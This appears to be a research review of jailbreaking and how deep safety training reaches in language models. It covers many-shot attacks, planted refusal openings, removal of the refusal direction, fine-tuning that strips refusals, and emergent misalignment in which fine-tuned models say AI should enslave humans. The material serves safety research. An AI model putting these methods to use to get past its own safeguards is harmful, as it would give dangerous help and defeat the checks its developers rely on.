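Blocking was probably also off in the test without a jailbreak. If so, the model did most of these tasks when simply asked, so the results do not show that the jailbreak overcame its training. The training was not preventing these tasks to begin with, perhaps because defenders do the same kind of work. The experiment does show that protections outside the model stopped most of this attack and that fixes stopped the rest. It did not test attacks that OpenAI had not yet seen, and the UK institute kept finding those.

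In biology, OpenAI reports separate results for the trained model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On harmless questions about advanced biology, it avoided unnecessary refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. The monitoring system caught 94.8% of a separate set of difficult cases.

How well two such layers work together depends on whether they fail on the same requests:

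share that gets through = share the model answers × share of those that the monitor misses

If a model answers 5.7% of dangerous requests and a monitor independently misses 5.2% of whatever reaches it, only about 0.3% get through. If every request the monitor misses is one the model also answers, 5.2% get through, and the monitor adds almost nothing. OpenAI trains the model and its monitors separately to make them less likely to fail on the same requests. But an attacker looks for a wording that defeats both, so a calculation that assumes independence overstates the protection against a skilled attacker.

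The trained layer can also improve, according to OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI tested its models against known prompt injections in search results and other tools, and the share they resisted rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it concentrated on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model itself for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks, including in long conversations, and refuses fewer harmless requests, so greater caution alone does not explain the gain.

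The Italian audit is harder to interpret because Anthropic's production filters, which Franco did not set out to test, may have affected the results. A language model normally refuses in words, so some of the empty replies may have come from a filter that stopped the answer. Filters might also explain why both Fable models almost never gave help with hacking, while Opus 4.8 did so in 11.4% of searches. Without a test that switches Anthropic's classifiers off, Fable 5's low success rate does not show how well RLHF constrains the model.

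### Whether developer effort explains the gains

The UK institute's view is that developers' effort matters more than a model's capability. The best evidence for this is the model that took 10 minutes to break on one type of request and five hours on another. Its general ability was the same both times, and Davies attributes the difference to dedicated investment in a narrow set of dangerous subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is further evidence, because it was a strong model and a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked on it. FAR.AI likewise credits the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment.

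None of these studies measured effort across companies. The UK institute infers it largely from what companies have deployed, which risks circular reasoning if strong safeguards count as evidence that a company tried hard. OpenAI is unusual in publishing a figure for its effort. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, a common AI chip. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for over a month. The UK institute, helped by its inside access, still broke the hacking safeguards in every round. Heavy investment had made the product hard to break with FAR.AI's toolkit, but experts could still find universal jailbreaks.

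Work on one weakness may also do little for others, or may coincide with new ones. Unless the change of attacker explains the audit's results, Fable 5.1 became safer on requests involving children but easier to persuade on most other subjects in the same release. That pattern would depend on which harms the developer worked on and whether anyone rechecked the rest, and the company's total spending would not predict it.

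Capability may still matter indirectly. A more capable model can learn more from the same safety examples, as the larger classifiers did in Howe and colleagues' experiments, and a company can use it to build a better monitor. But the institute warns that an attacker and a strong model might converse in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. In that case, upgrading the model but not the monitor would make the product easier to attack.

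## Explanations of why attacks keep succeeding

Expert testers keep finding attacks that work even on well-protected models, and researchers offer three main explanations. First, safety training may make bad behaviour rarer without removing it, so the right prompt can bring it back. Second, safety training may conflict with the model's other training objectives, or cover fewer situations than the model can handle. Third, attackers may be exploiting a weakness that nearly all trained neural networks share. The explanations differ on how deeply safety training changes a model and on whether larger models should be safer, but more than one can be true of the same model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

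### Bad behaviour that becomes rare but stays available

A pretrained model learns from abusive writers as well as considerate ones. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

The weight α is the bad source's share before the model has read any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt then acts as evidence about which source is writing:

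odds of the bad source = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)

A page of insults is much more likely to come from an abusive writer than a polite one, so a model gives more weight to abusive continuations when its prompt contains such a page. A request to play a villain could work the same way, which would explain the role-play failures that Anthropic's staff found in 2022.

In a simplified case, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by e^0.5, or about 1.65:

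| Starting weight of the bad source | Starting odds | Sentences until it outweighs the good source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 14 |
| 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | 28 |

Making the bad source a hundred times rarer, from 0.1 to 0.001, costs the attacker only nine more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, some prompt of the following length, in sentences, will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad source:

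length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Here β is the least evidence that a sentence adds on average, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to +1. With α at 0.001, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the length is about 21 sentences. That is more than the 14 in the table because the theorem requires the bad source to take over almost completely, not just to have better than even odds.

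The same reasoning applies to some common defences. Fixed safety instructions at the start of a prompt lengthen the required attack roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, each refusal counts as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to outweigh the model's replies too. Picking the best of n answers adds log(n)/β sentences to the required attack. For the 16 answers Anthropic used in rejection sampling, that would be five or six sentences at β = 0.5. This would be a real obstacle for crowdworkers, who mostly gave up within four turns.

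### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that a model's output comes from two sources has little content by itself, because any output can be divided that way. The theorem also needs the bad source to keep behaving badly after any prompt. Real text fits this condition less well, since people who write abusive posts also write ordinary ones. A language model gives every possible sentence some probability, so training can hardly reduce the probability of bad text to exactly zero. But a tiny chance of one bad sentence does not show that the model contains a source that would keep behaving badly.

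In the theorem, the attacker's sentences also count as evidence about who is writing the reply. But *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that developers train chat models to treat the user's text differently from the assistant's earlier turns. A model that distinguishes the two well could read a page of insults from a user without becoming more likely to write insults itself.

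Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. When they prompted the original model with text sampled from this copy, it began to behave badly after about three sentences. But they measured traits such as disagreeableness, not whether the model would give usable instructions for a crime. They also scored only the next sentence, so the test does not show whether the model would keep misbehaving through a long answer.

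The experiments also suggested an unwelcome side effect of RLHF. The estimate of β was five times as high for the RLHF model as for the pretrained model, so RLHF might make the bad source rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. In the simplified case, if training cut the starting weight from 0.1 to 0.001 but raised the evidence in each sentence from 0.5 to 2.5, the attacker would need three sentences instead of five. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and the estimates are only weak evidence for it because they depend on the fine-tuned copy.

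### What happens as the examples accumulate

In 2024 Anthropic ran what amounts to a large test of this explanation. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave models long prompts containing invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, followed by a new request. Five examples never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

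−log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−a) + K

Here, n is the number of examples. A larger C makes the harmful answer less likely to begin with, and a larger exponent a makes the protection weaken faster as n increases. The curve approaches K as prompts become very long.

Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce a. Training models specifically to respond well to prompts with up to ten bad examples, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning, had the same result. Raising C still makes attacks harder. With K at zero and a at 0.25, doubling C would force an attacker to use 16 times as many examples, for example 4,096 instead of 256. That might exceed the model's maximum prompt length, but developers keep extending those limits. During 2023, the longest prompts that public models accepted grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

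Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. Learning from examples in a prompt is a useful ability that improves with size, and Anil and colleagues found similar curves on tasks unrelated to safety. On this explanation, a larger model can be easier to attack, and a defence that stops a model learning from bad examples may also make it worse at learning from good ones.

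These results support the idea that safety training leaves bad behaviour available, but they do not fit the simplified case in which every example carries the same evidence. In that case, the negative log-probability would fall in a nearly straight line and then quickly reach its floor. Under the power law, it instead falls fastest at the start, so later examples add less evidence.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build this into the calculation:

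log-odds of the bad behaviour = b + g × N^(1 − d)

Here b is the starting log-odds, g sets the strength of the evidence from N examples, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. With g and d both at 0.5, bad behaviour with a starting weight of 0.1 becomes more likely than not after 20 examples, and with a starting weight of 0.001 after 191. The attacker therefore needs 171 more examples to overcome a hundredfold reduction in the starting weight, compared with nine more sentences in the simplified case. Making bad behaviour rarer is thus better protection than the simplified case suggests.

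This formula gives an S-shaped curve when success is plotted against N^(1 − d), so a model can seem unaffected by a few dozen examples and then change abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues predicted where the change would come in Llama 3.1 8B, and their predictions correlated with the observed points at 0.97. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and averaged its answers over many prompts.

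### Whether training can do more than lower the odds

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas, one of them derived from probability theory, on seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the probability-based formula's good fit does not prove that models weigh evidence in the way it describes. The paper also used this formula to compare Llama 3.1 before and after instruction training. The training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back.

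Experiments on very small models suggest that how deeply training changes a model may depend on the amount of training. Light training mostly changed how likely the model was to produce an unwanted pattern, while heavier training also damaged the information it held about the pattern. Larger models needed more training before the change took effect. A developer who makes a model bigger without adding safety training might therefore have shallower control over its behavior.

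Ackerman and Panickssery did change the exponent. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad behaviour that end with a proper reply. The curve became much flatter, and on some test sets it no longer fell at all. Even with 48 bad examples in the prompt, the attack almost never worked on the trained model, which also refused fewer harmless requests than before. Their training prompts contained up to 65 bad examples, compared with ten in Anthropic's experiment, which may explain the different results. However, they tested one small model with a short prompt limit. On one test set they projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, which would take a prompt four times longer than the model could read.

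Newer models can still be vulnerable to a handful of examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that combined three harmless examples with zero to five harmful ones. As the number of harmful examples rose from zero to five, the success rates were 0%, 28%, 56%, 54%, 70% and 94%. The average rose gradually because requests differed in how many harmful examples they needed. The model complied with easy requests, such as one about lock-picking, after a single harmful example, while the hardest requests needed all five.

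Some defences work better than they would if a model simply added up the examples in its prompt. Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 bad examples and succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals first reduced this only to 54%, but written warnings before and after the attack cut it to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a single safe example at the end of the prompt also reduces success substantially. If every example counted equally regardless of its position, one safe example could not offset hundreds of bad ones. Safety-trained models seem to respond strongly to a reminder, even when bad examples have almost overridden their training.

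### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where an attacker makes refusal conflict with something else that training rewards, such as following instructions or continuing a text naturally. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a request falls within the model's abilities but outside the situations its safety training covered.

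Competing objectives would explain why attacks succeed when they use role-play, give a harmful request a respectable excuse, or dictate a form of answer that leaves no natural room to refuse. Mismatched generalisation would explain the success of requests in code, rare languages or unusual formats. It could also explain why Yang and colleagues' larger models did worse than smaller ones when a jailbreak appeared in their own reasoning, since safety training had presumably covered users' messages far more thoroughly than the models' reasoning.

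Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on 32 harmful requests, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic had already used in their own red teaming. To check that conflict was the cause, they compared attacks with versions altered to remove it. GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 requests when instructed not to use the usual language of refusal, and none when those instructions were reversed. It answered seven when told to start with an agreeable opening and two when told to start with a neutral one, a difference small enough to be chance. For every request, at least one method worked on each of the three models tested.

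The results for coverage show how a weakness can appear as models improve. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests written in a common computer encoding, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the text. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety measures have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity", since a filter cannot block a request written in a code it cannot read.

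They also argue that scaling models up will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. They cite an OpenAI training objective that penalises departures from the original model and rewards predicting ordinary text. This part of the argument is weaker for Anthropic's 2022 models, where the penalty for such departures was almost negligible and larger preference models handled the conflicting comparisons better. Scaling can therefore ease the conflict without removing it.

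A larger model gains abilities that safety training may not have covered, but it can also generalize further from its training examples. Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers, for instance, coped better than the smaller ones when the position of an attack string changed slightly.

Developers have since closed many of the gaps that Wei and colleagues found. In Franco's 2026 audit, encodings and other fixed disguises almost never worked. Wei and colleagues had doubted that more data could fix such failures, but it evidently can once a developer knows about them. The fixes may be narrow, however. In 2023, Claude v1.3 resisted a public role-play jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that a model can resist several techniques separately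 but fail when they are combined.

If this explanation is right, a model might refuse firmly and for good reasons in every situation its training covered, yet be unconstrained in a new one because none of that training is relevant to it.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

Similar failures occur in systems with no harmful behaviour to suppress. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their best opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. This opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in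 over 90% of games without help from a computer.

More computing time per move helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. Even when it searched ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of games.

KataGo is trained to win, and these defeats do not show that it is only pretending to play well or that its skill is superficial. By the same reasoning, a successful jailbreak does not show that a language model lacks a real disposition to refuse. The disposition may be strong across almost every input and still fail on a few that an attacker finds by searching. Competing objectives cannot explain KataGo's defeats, because playing robustly and playing well are the same aim in Go.

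The comparison with KataGo is imperfect. KataGo makes a mistake by its own standard, typically predicting a win with over 99% confidence until just before it loses the ring. A jailbroken language model, by contrast, often does exactly what the attacker asks, and does it well, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The comparison works best for attacks that stop a model from recognising a request as harmful. It is less useful for explaining cases where the model recognises the harm and helps anyway.

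A developer who accepts the comparison still has a problem, because people rely on refusals exactly when someone is searching for a failure. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo-style programs: training on positions from the known attack, nine rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. None of them withstood newly trained opponents. After the nine rounds, a new opponent trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting. The opponent used another version of the ring attack, which human players would find no harder to stop than the original.

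Go programs should be easier to defend than language models, because the rules allow few moves, the winner is clear, and the programs already play far better than people. If training against a known trick does not protect a Go program from close variants of it, a developer has little reason to assume that patching one jailbreak will stop similar ones. The defences did make some attacks require more resources, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks impractical. How far anyone can rely on a model's trained disposition then depends on the resources an attacker is willing to use.

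### Observations that would tell them apart

Mismatched generalisation and worst-case failure overlap, since an attacker who searches widely enough will find whatever the training missed. Tseng and colleagues themselves suspect that KataGo met too little variety while playing against itself. Still, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Lowered probability | Competing objectives | Gaps in coverage | Worst-case failure |
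|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding bad examples to a prompt | Success rises steadily | Little effect unless they add a reason to comply | Success rises if training lacked such prompts | No regular pattern |
| New attacks after training on old ones | Longer versions of the old ones | Better reasons to comply | Unfamiliar kinds of input | Close variants of the old ones |
| The model's assessment of a request it answers | Harmful | Harmful | Often harmless or unclear | Mistakenly harmless |
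| A larger model with the same safety data | Needs fewer bad examples | Little change | Has more unprotected abilities | Costs more to attack but still fails |

The many-shot results match the first column on both examples and size, at least for models without special training against such prompts. Failures in unfamiliar places, such as a model's own reasoning, are consistent with gaps in coverage. The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.6 looks more like the Go experiments, because the Institute's testers kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI's fixes.

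Steady gains from extra attack computing power do less to distinguish between these explanations, because all of them are consistent with such gains. The test itself can also affect the shape of the curve that plots these gains. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success over repeated attempts does not follow one fixed power law, and that the curve can appear to change because a test set contains only a limited number of very hard requests.

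When a chat model complies with a harmful request, its answer alone doesn't show whether it misread the request or recognised the harm and helped anyway, because it could write the same text in either case. The model's assessment of the request would be more revealing. Researchers could read KataGo's predicted chance of winning at each move and see that it had misjudged the position, but a chat model gives no such running estimate. Asking it afterwards whether the request was harmful changes the prompt, and may bring back the caution that the attack had overcome.

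## How deep safety training reaches inside the model

Researchers who have a model's parameters can look beyond its answers by comparing it with its pretrained version and reading the activity inside the network. They use these methods to measure the "depth" of safety training in three ways: how far training moved the model's output probabilities, where in an answer the change lies, and how easily someone can undo it. These measures may disagree. For example, training might change the output probabilities a great deal, but only for the first few words of an answer.

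### How far training moves the model

Bai and colleagues measured distance as the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. For much of RLHF training, the preference model's score rose roughly in line with the square root of this distance:

gain in reward ≈ constant × √KL

Doubling the gain took about four times the KL divergence. Policies of different sizes trained against the same preference model had roughly parallel curves.

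The explanation is that a small change in the model's probabilities raises KL in proportion to the square of the change, but moves reward in direct proportion. KL rises with the square because it is zero when two models are identical and can never be negative. Reward moves in direct proportion because nobody had optimised the starting model for it, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests and the reward is the share it refuses. Raising that share to 55% increases reward by 0.05 at a KL of about 0.005. Raising it to 60% doubles the increase in reward to 0.10 and quadruples the KL to about 0.020.

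Bai and colleagues concluded that most of RLHF stays within the range where this small-change argument holds. They also noticed that the curves resembled those for rejection sampling, which can only choose among replies the starting model would write, so they conjectured that RLHF may focus a model on some of its existing behaviours more than it teaches new ones. They called the distinction "subtle, perhaps ill-defined" and suggested using the straight part of the curve to define it more precisely. They also guessed, more boldly, that the line might be an upper limit on reward.

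That guess was partly right. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the following limit for starting models that rarely produce replies with extreme rewards:

gain in reward ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

This bound has the same form as Aouad and colleagues' but without the limit set by the amount of data. Again, σ measures how widely the starting model's replies vary, in this case in reward. Picking the best of 16 replies gives a KL of at most about 1.8, so it can raise the reward by at most about 1.9σ. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the gain is about 1.8σ.

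The proof holds for any training algorithm, so the square root is weaker evidence of selection. Training that made an extremely rare behaviour common would be subject to the same limit. Gao and colleagues also found that preference scores grew roughly linearly with √KL at large distances, so a straight line does not prove that the changes are small.

Gao and colleagues warn against treating KL as a general measure of how much training has done. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than rejection sampling to achieve similar results, and they note that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Refusal could be such a case. If a starting model refuses 1% of harmful requests and the trained model refuses 99%, the decision to refuse accounts for a KL of only about 4.5. Bai and colleagues' policies could move many times further, so total KL is a poor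 guide to how thoroughly training changed the handling of harmful requests.

### Selecting behaviour or teaching it

Later researchers tested the conjecture by giving models many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours, the starting model should match the trained model when given enough attempts. Most of these tests used models rewarded for correct answers rather than for answers people prefer, so they provide only indirect evidence about RLHF.

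Some results fit the view that reinforcement learning selects among behaviors a model already has. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and less varied in what it tried.

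Agents that use tools seem to gain more. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information. They tested it on 100 questions where the result of one search determines what to look for next. Given 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 and the trained agent solved 81. The agent gained five questions and lost one, a difference that could be chance. A copy trained to imitate worked examples of the same training problems solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved, a difference less likely to be chance. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the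 number of attempts grew, with several training algorithms and types of model.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a target behaviour only about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete successes taught it nothing, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour, although a few hundred samples from the starting model would probably have included the behaviour already.

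When training moves a model far from the original, it becomes hard to tell whether it has selected among replies the model could already give or taught it new ones. In their largest rejection-sampling experiment, Gao and colleagues chose the best of 60,000 replies, which gave a KL divergence of about 10. Reaching 20 this way would take more than a billion replies. Training that makes such a rare reply routine has, for practical purposes, taught the model something new.

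Training is more likely to select refusal than tool use from what a model already learned, since pretraining text contains many examples of people declining requests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved sources. But later training can also add new features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the internal features of a small Gemma model before and after chat training. After correcting for a flaw that makes shared features look new, the researchers still found several features specific to the chat model that responded to different triggers for refusal.

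### The first few words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken model. At every position in the answer, they compared the next-token predictions of the safety-trained model and its pretrained version:

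change at position k = KL(trained prediction, pretrained prediction), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

In both model families tested, Llama 2 and Gemma at 7 billion parameters, safety training changed the model's predictions much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its continuation much as the pretrained one did.

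The openings of real refusals fit this result. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then gave the pretrained models, which had no safety training, the opening of a refusal to continue. The pretrained Llama 2 normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% after the most effective opening. For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models could already write a refusal once they were given its first words. For refusals, this is good evidence for the selection conjecture.

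Ordinary RLHF does little to train a model's behavior past the opening of an answer, because the preference model scores only answers that the language model writes itself. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and then continues it 90% of the time. It gives a complete harmful answer in only 0.09% of tries, so training rarely penalizes one. But an attacker who can supply the opening will succeed 90% of the time.

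To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples in which an answer begins harmfully, breaks off and turns into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests and mixed in ordinary ones to preserve the model's usual behaviour. The change from the pretrained model now extended much further into the answer, and attacks succeeded less often:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
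| Planted opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Planted opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The large improvement against planted openings is unsurprising, because they closely resemble the new training examples. The other two attacks are a better test of whether the training generalised. It did, though the optimised text still worked about half as often as before. The deeper training made the model only slightly less useful. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

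A shallow change can still be hard to get past in ordinary conversation. This experiment used the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Panfilov and colleagues estimate, from a fitted curve, is hard to break even for a strong attacking model. Token depth is therefore most useful for predicting the success of attacks that control or disturb the start of an answer, and much less useful when an attacker has to persuade the model to start answering.

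### Safety training that lasts through an answer

Research from 2026 treats shallow safety training as usual but avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard preference training. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models trained in stages also resisted planted openings better.

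Models that reason before answering produce longer outputs, which leaves more room for the effect of safety training to fade. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tracked two existing sets of safety-tuned reasoning models and found that their KL divergence from the base model was either low throughout or declined as the reasoning went on. Its own training method kept the divergence higher throughout the reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similarly lasting change on harmful requests, with very little change on general ones. The contrast between the two kinds of request matters because a model that had changed on all requests would also show a large KL divergence late in its answers, without being any safer.

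Developers can also choose which part of a response safety training changes most. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The effect of this training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. By the usual measure, the rest of the answer is barely protected, but an attacker can no longer get past the safeguard by changing only the first few words.

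Most of these measurements come from developers testing their own methods, and a high KL shows that a model's predictions changed, but not that they improved. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement on leading commercial models because it requires the token probabilities of both the finished model and its pretrained version.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A network's internal activity can help show whether a jailbroken model fails to detect that a request is harmful, or detects the harm and complies anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and measured the activity at that marker. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly this activity separated harmful from harmless content. Activity at the ordinary words of the answer separated them much less clearly. The models evidently had information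 about the harm that was not controlling what they wrote.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal. A direction is a pattern of activity across many units that can be stronger or weaker. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained. At least for those jailbreaks, this fits the competing-objectives explanation better than the comparison with the Go program KataGo, because KataGo misjudged its own position.

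The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found such a direction in each. Removing it made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The largest models had the same weakness, so their greater size had not spread refusal widely enough across the network to protect it.

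*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions inside models that correspond to 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crimes, of unclear questions and of tasks a model cannot do. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and more specialised features that shaped the wording of the refusals.

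Having 11 directions gave little extra protection. Strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, raising both correct and mistaken refusals, and the choice of direction mostly affected how a model refused rather than whether it did. Removing a single direction built from all the categories weakened refusal broadly.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. In two pairs of models, one block of layers in the middle of the network transferred refusal best. The blocks' effects did not simply add up, however, and copying in more trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. Refusal is therefore concentrated enough to locate, but it depends on interactions within the network and does not work like a single switch.

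### How easily further training undoes refusals

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, usually for a particular task. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a small set of harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of its answers, where safety training had also changed them most.

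Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama 2 answered 23.4% of harmful requests, while Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems had little effect on either model. The damage therefore depends on both the model and the task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) traces it to gradual drift and distortion in the internal representations that support refusal.

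Qi and colleagues then penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes. With this penalty, Llama 2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on the summarising task, it answered 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with almost no loss of skill at summarising. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this penalty on its customers, but not on people who download the model.

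### Narrow training with broad effects

Removing refusals changes how a model responds to harmful requests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider effect, first reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning also makes a model give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

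This differed from the usual loss of refusals. The models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not show the same broad change. Flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect, which did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intention as well as the content.

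Safety training seems to reduce the broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code, but not prevent it. Pretrained models also became misaligned after the insecure-code training, so safety training cannot be the sole cause. They gave misaligned answers more often than the chat versions, although the researchers advise caution about that comparison. The researchers also cite OpenAI work that found a stronger effect in a helpful-only version of o3-mini than in safety-trained models.

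Emergent misalignment seems to be worse in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters. The paper also found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. But studies that Betley and colleagues review found the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters after training on other material, such as bad medical advice. The size at which it appears therefore depends on what the model learns and which questions the testers ask.

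The two papers also disagree about stopping the training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that this usually avoids misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues doubted it would be a simple fix, because in their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model the skill and the misalignment both kept growing after they first appeared. Developers who can accept slightly worse performance may find a safe stopping point in some models but not others.

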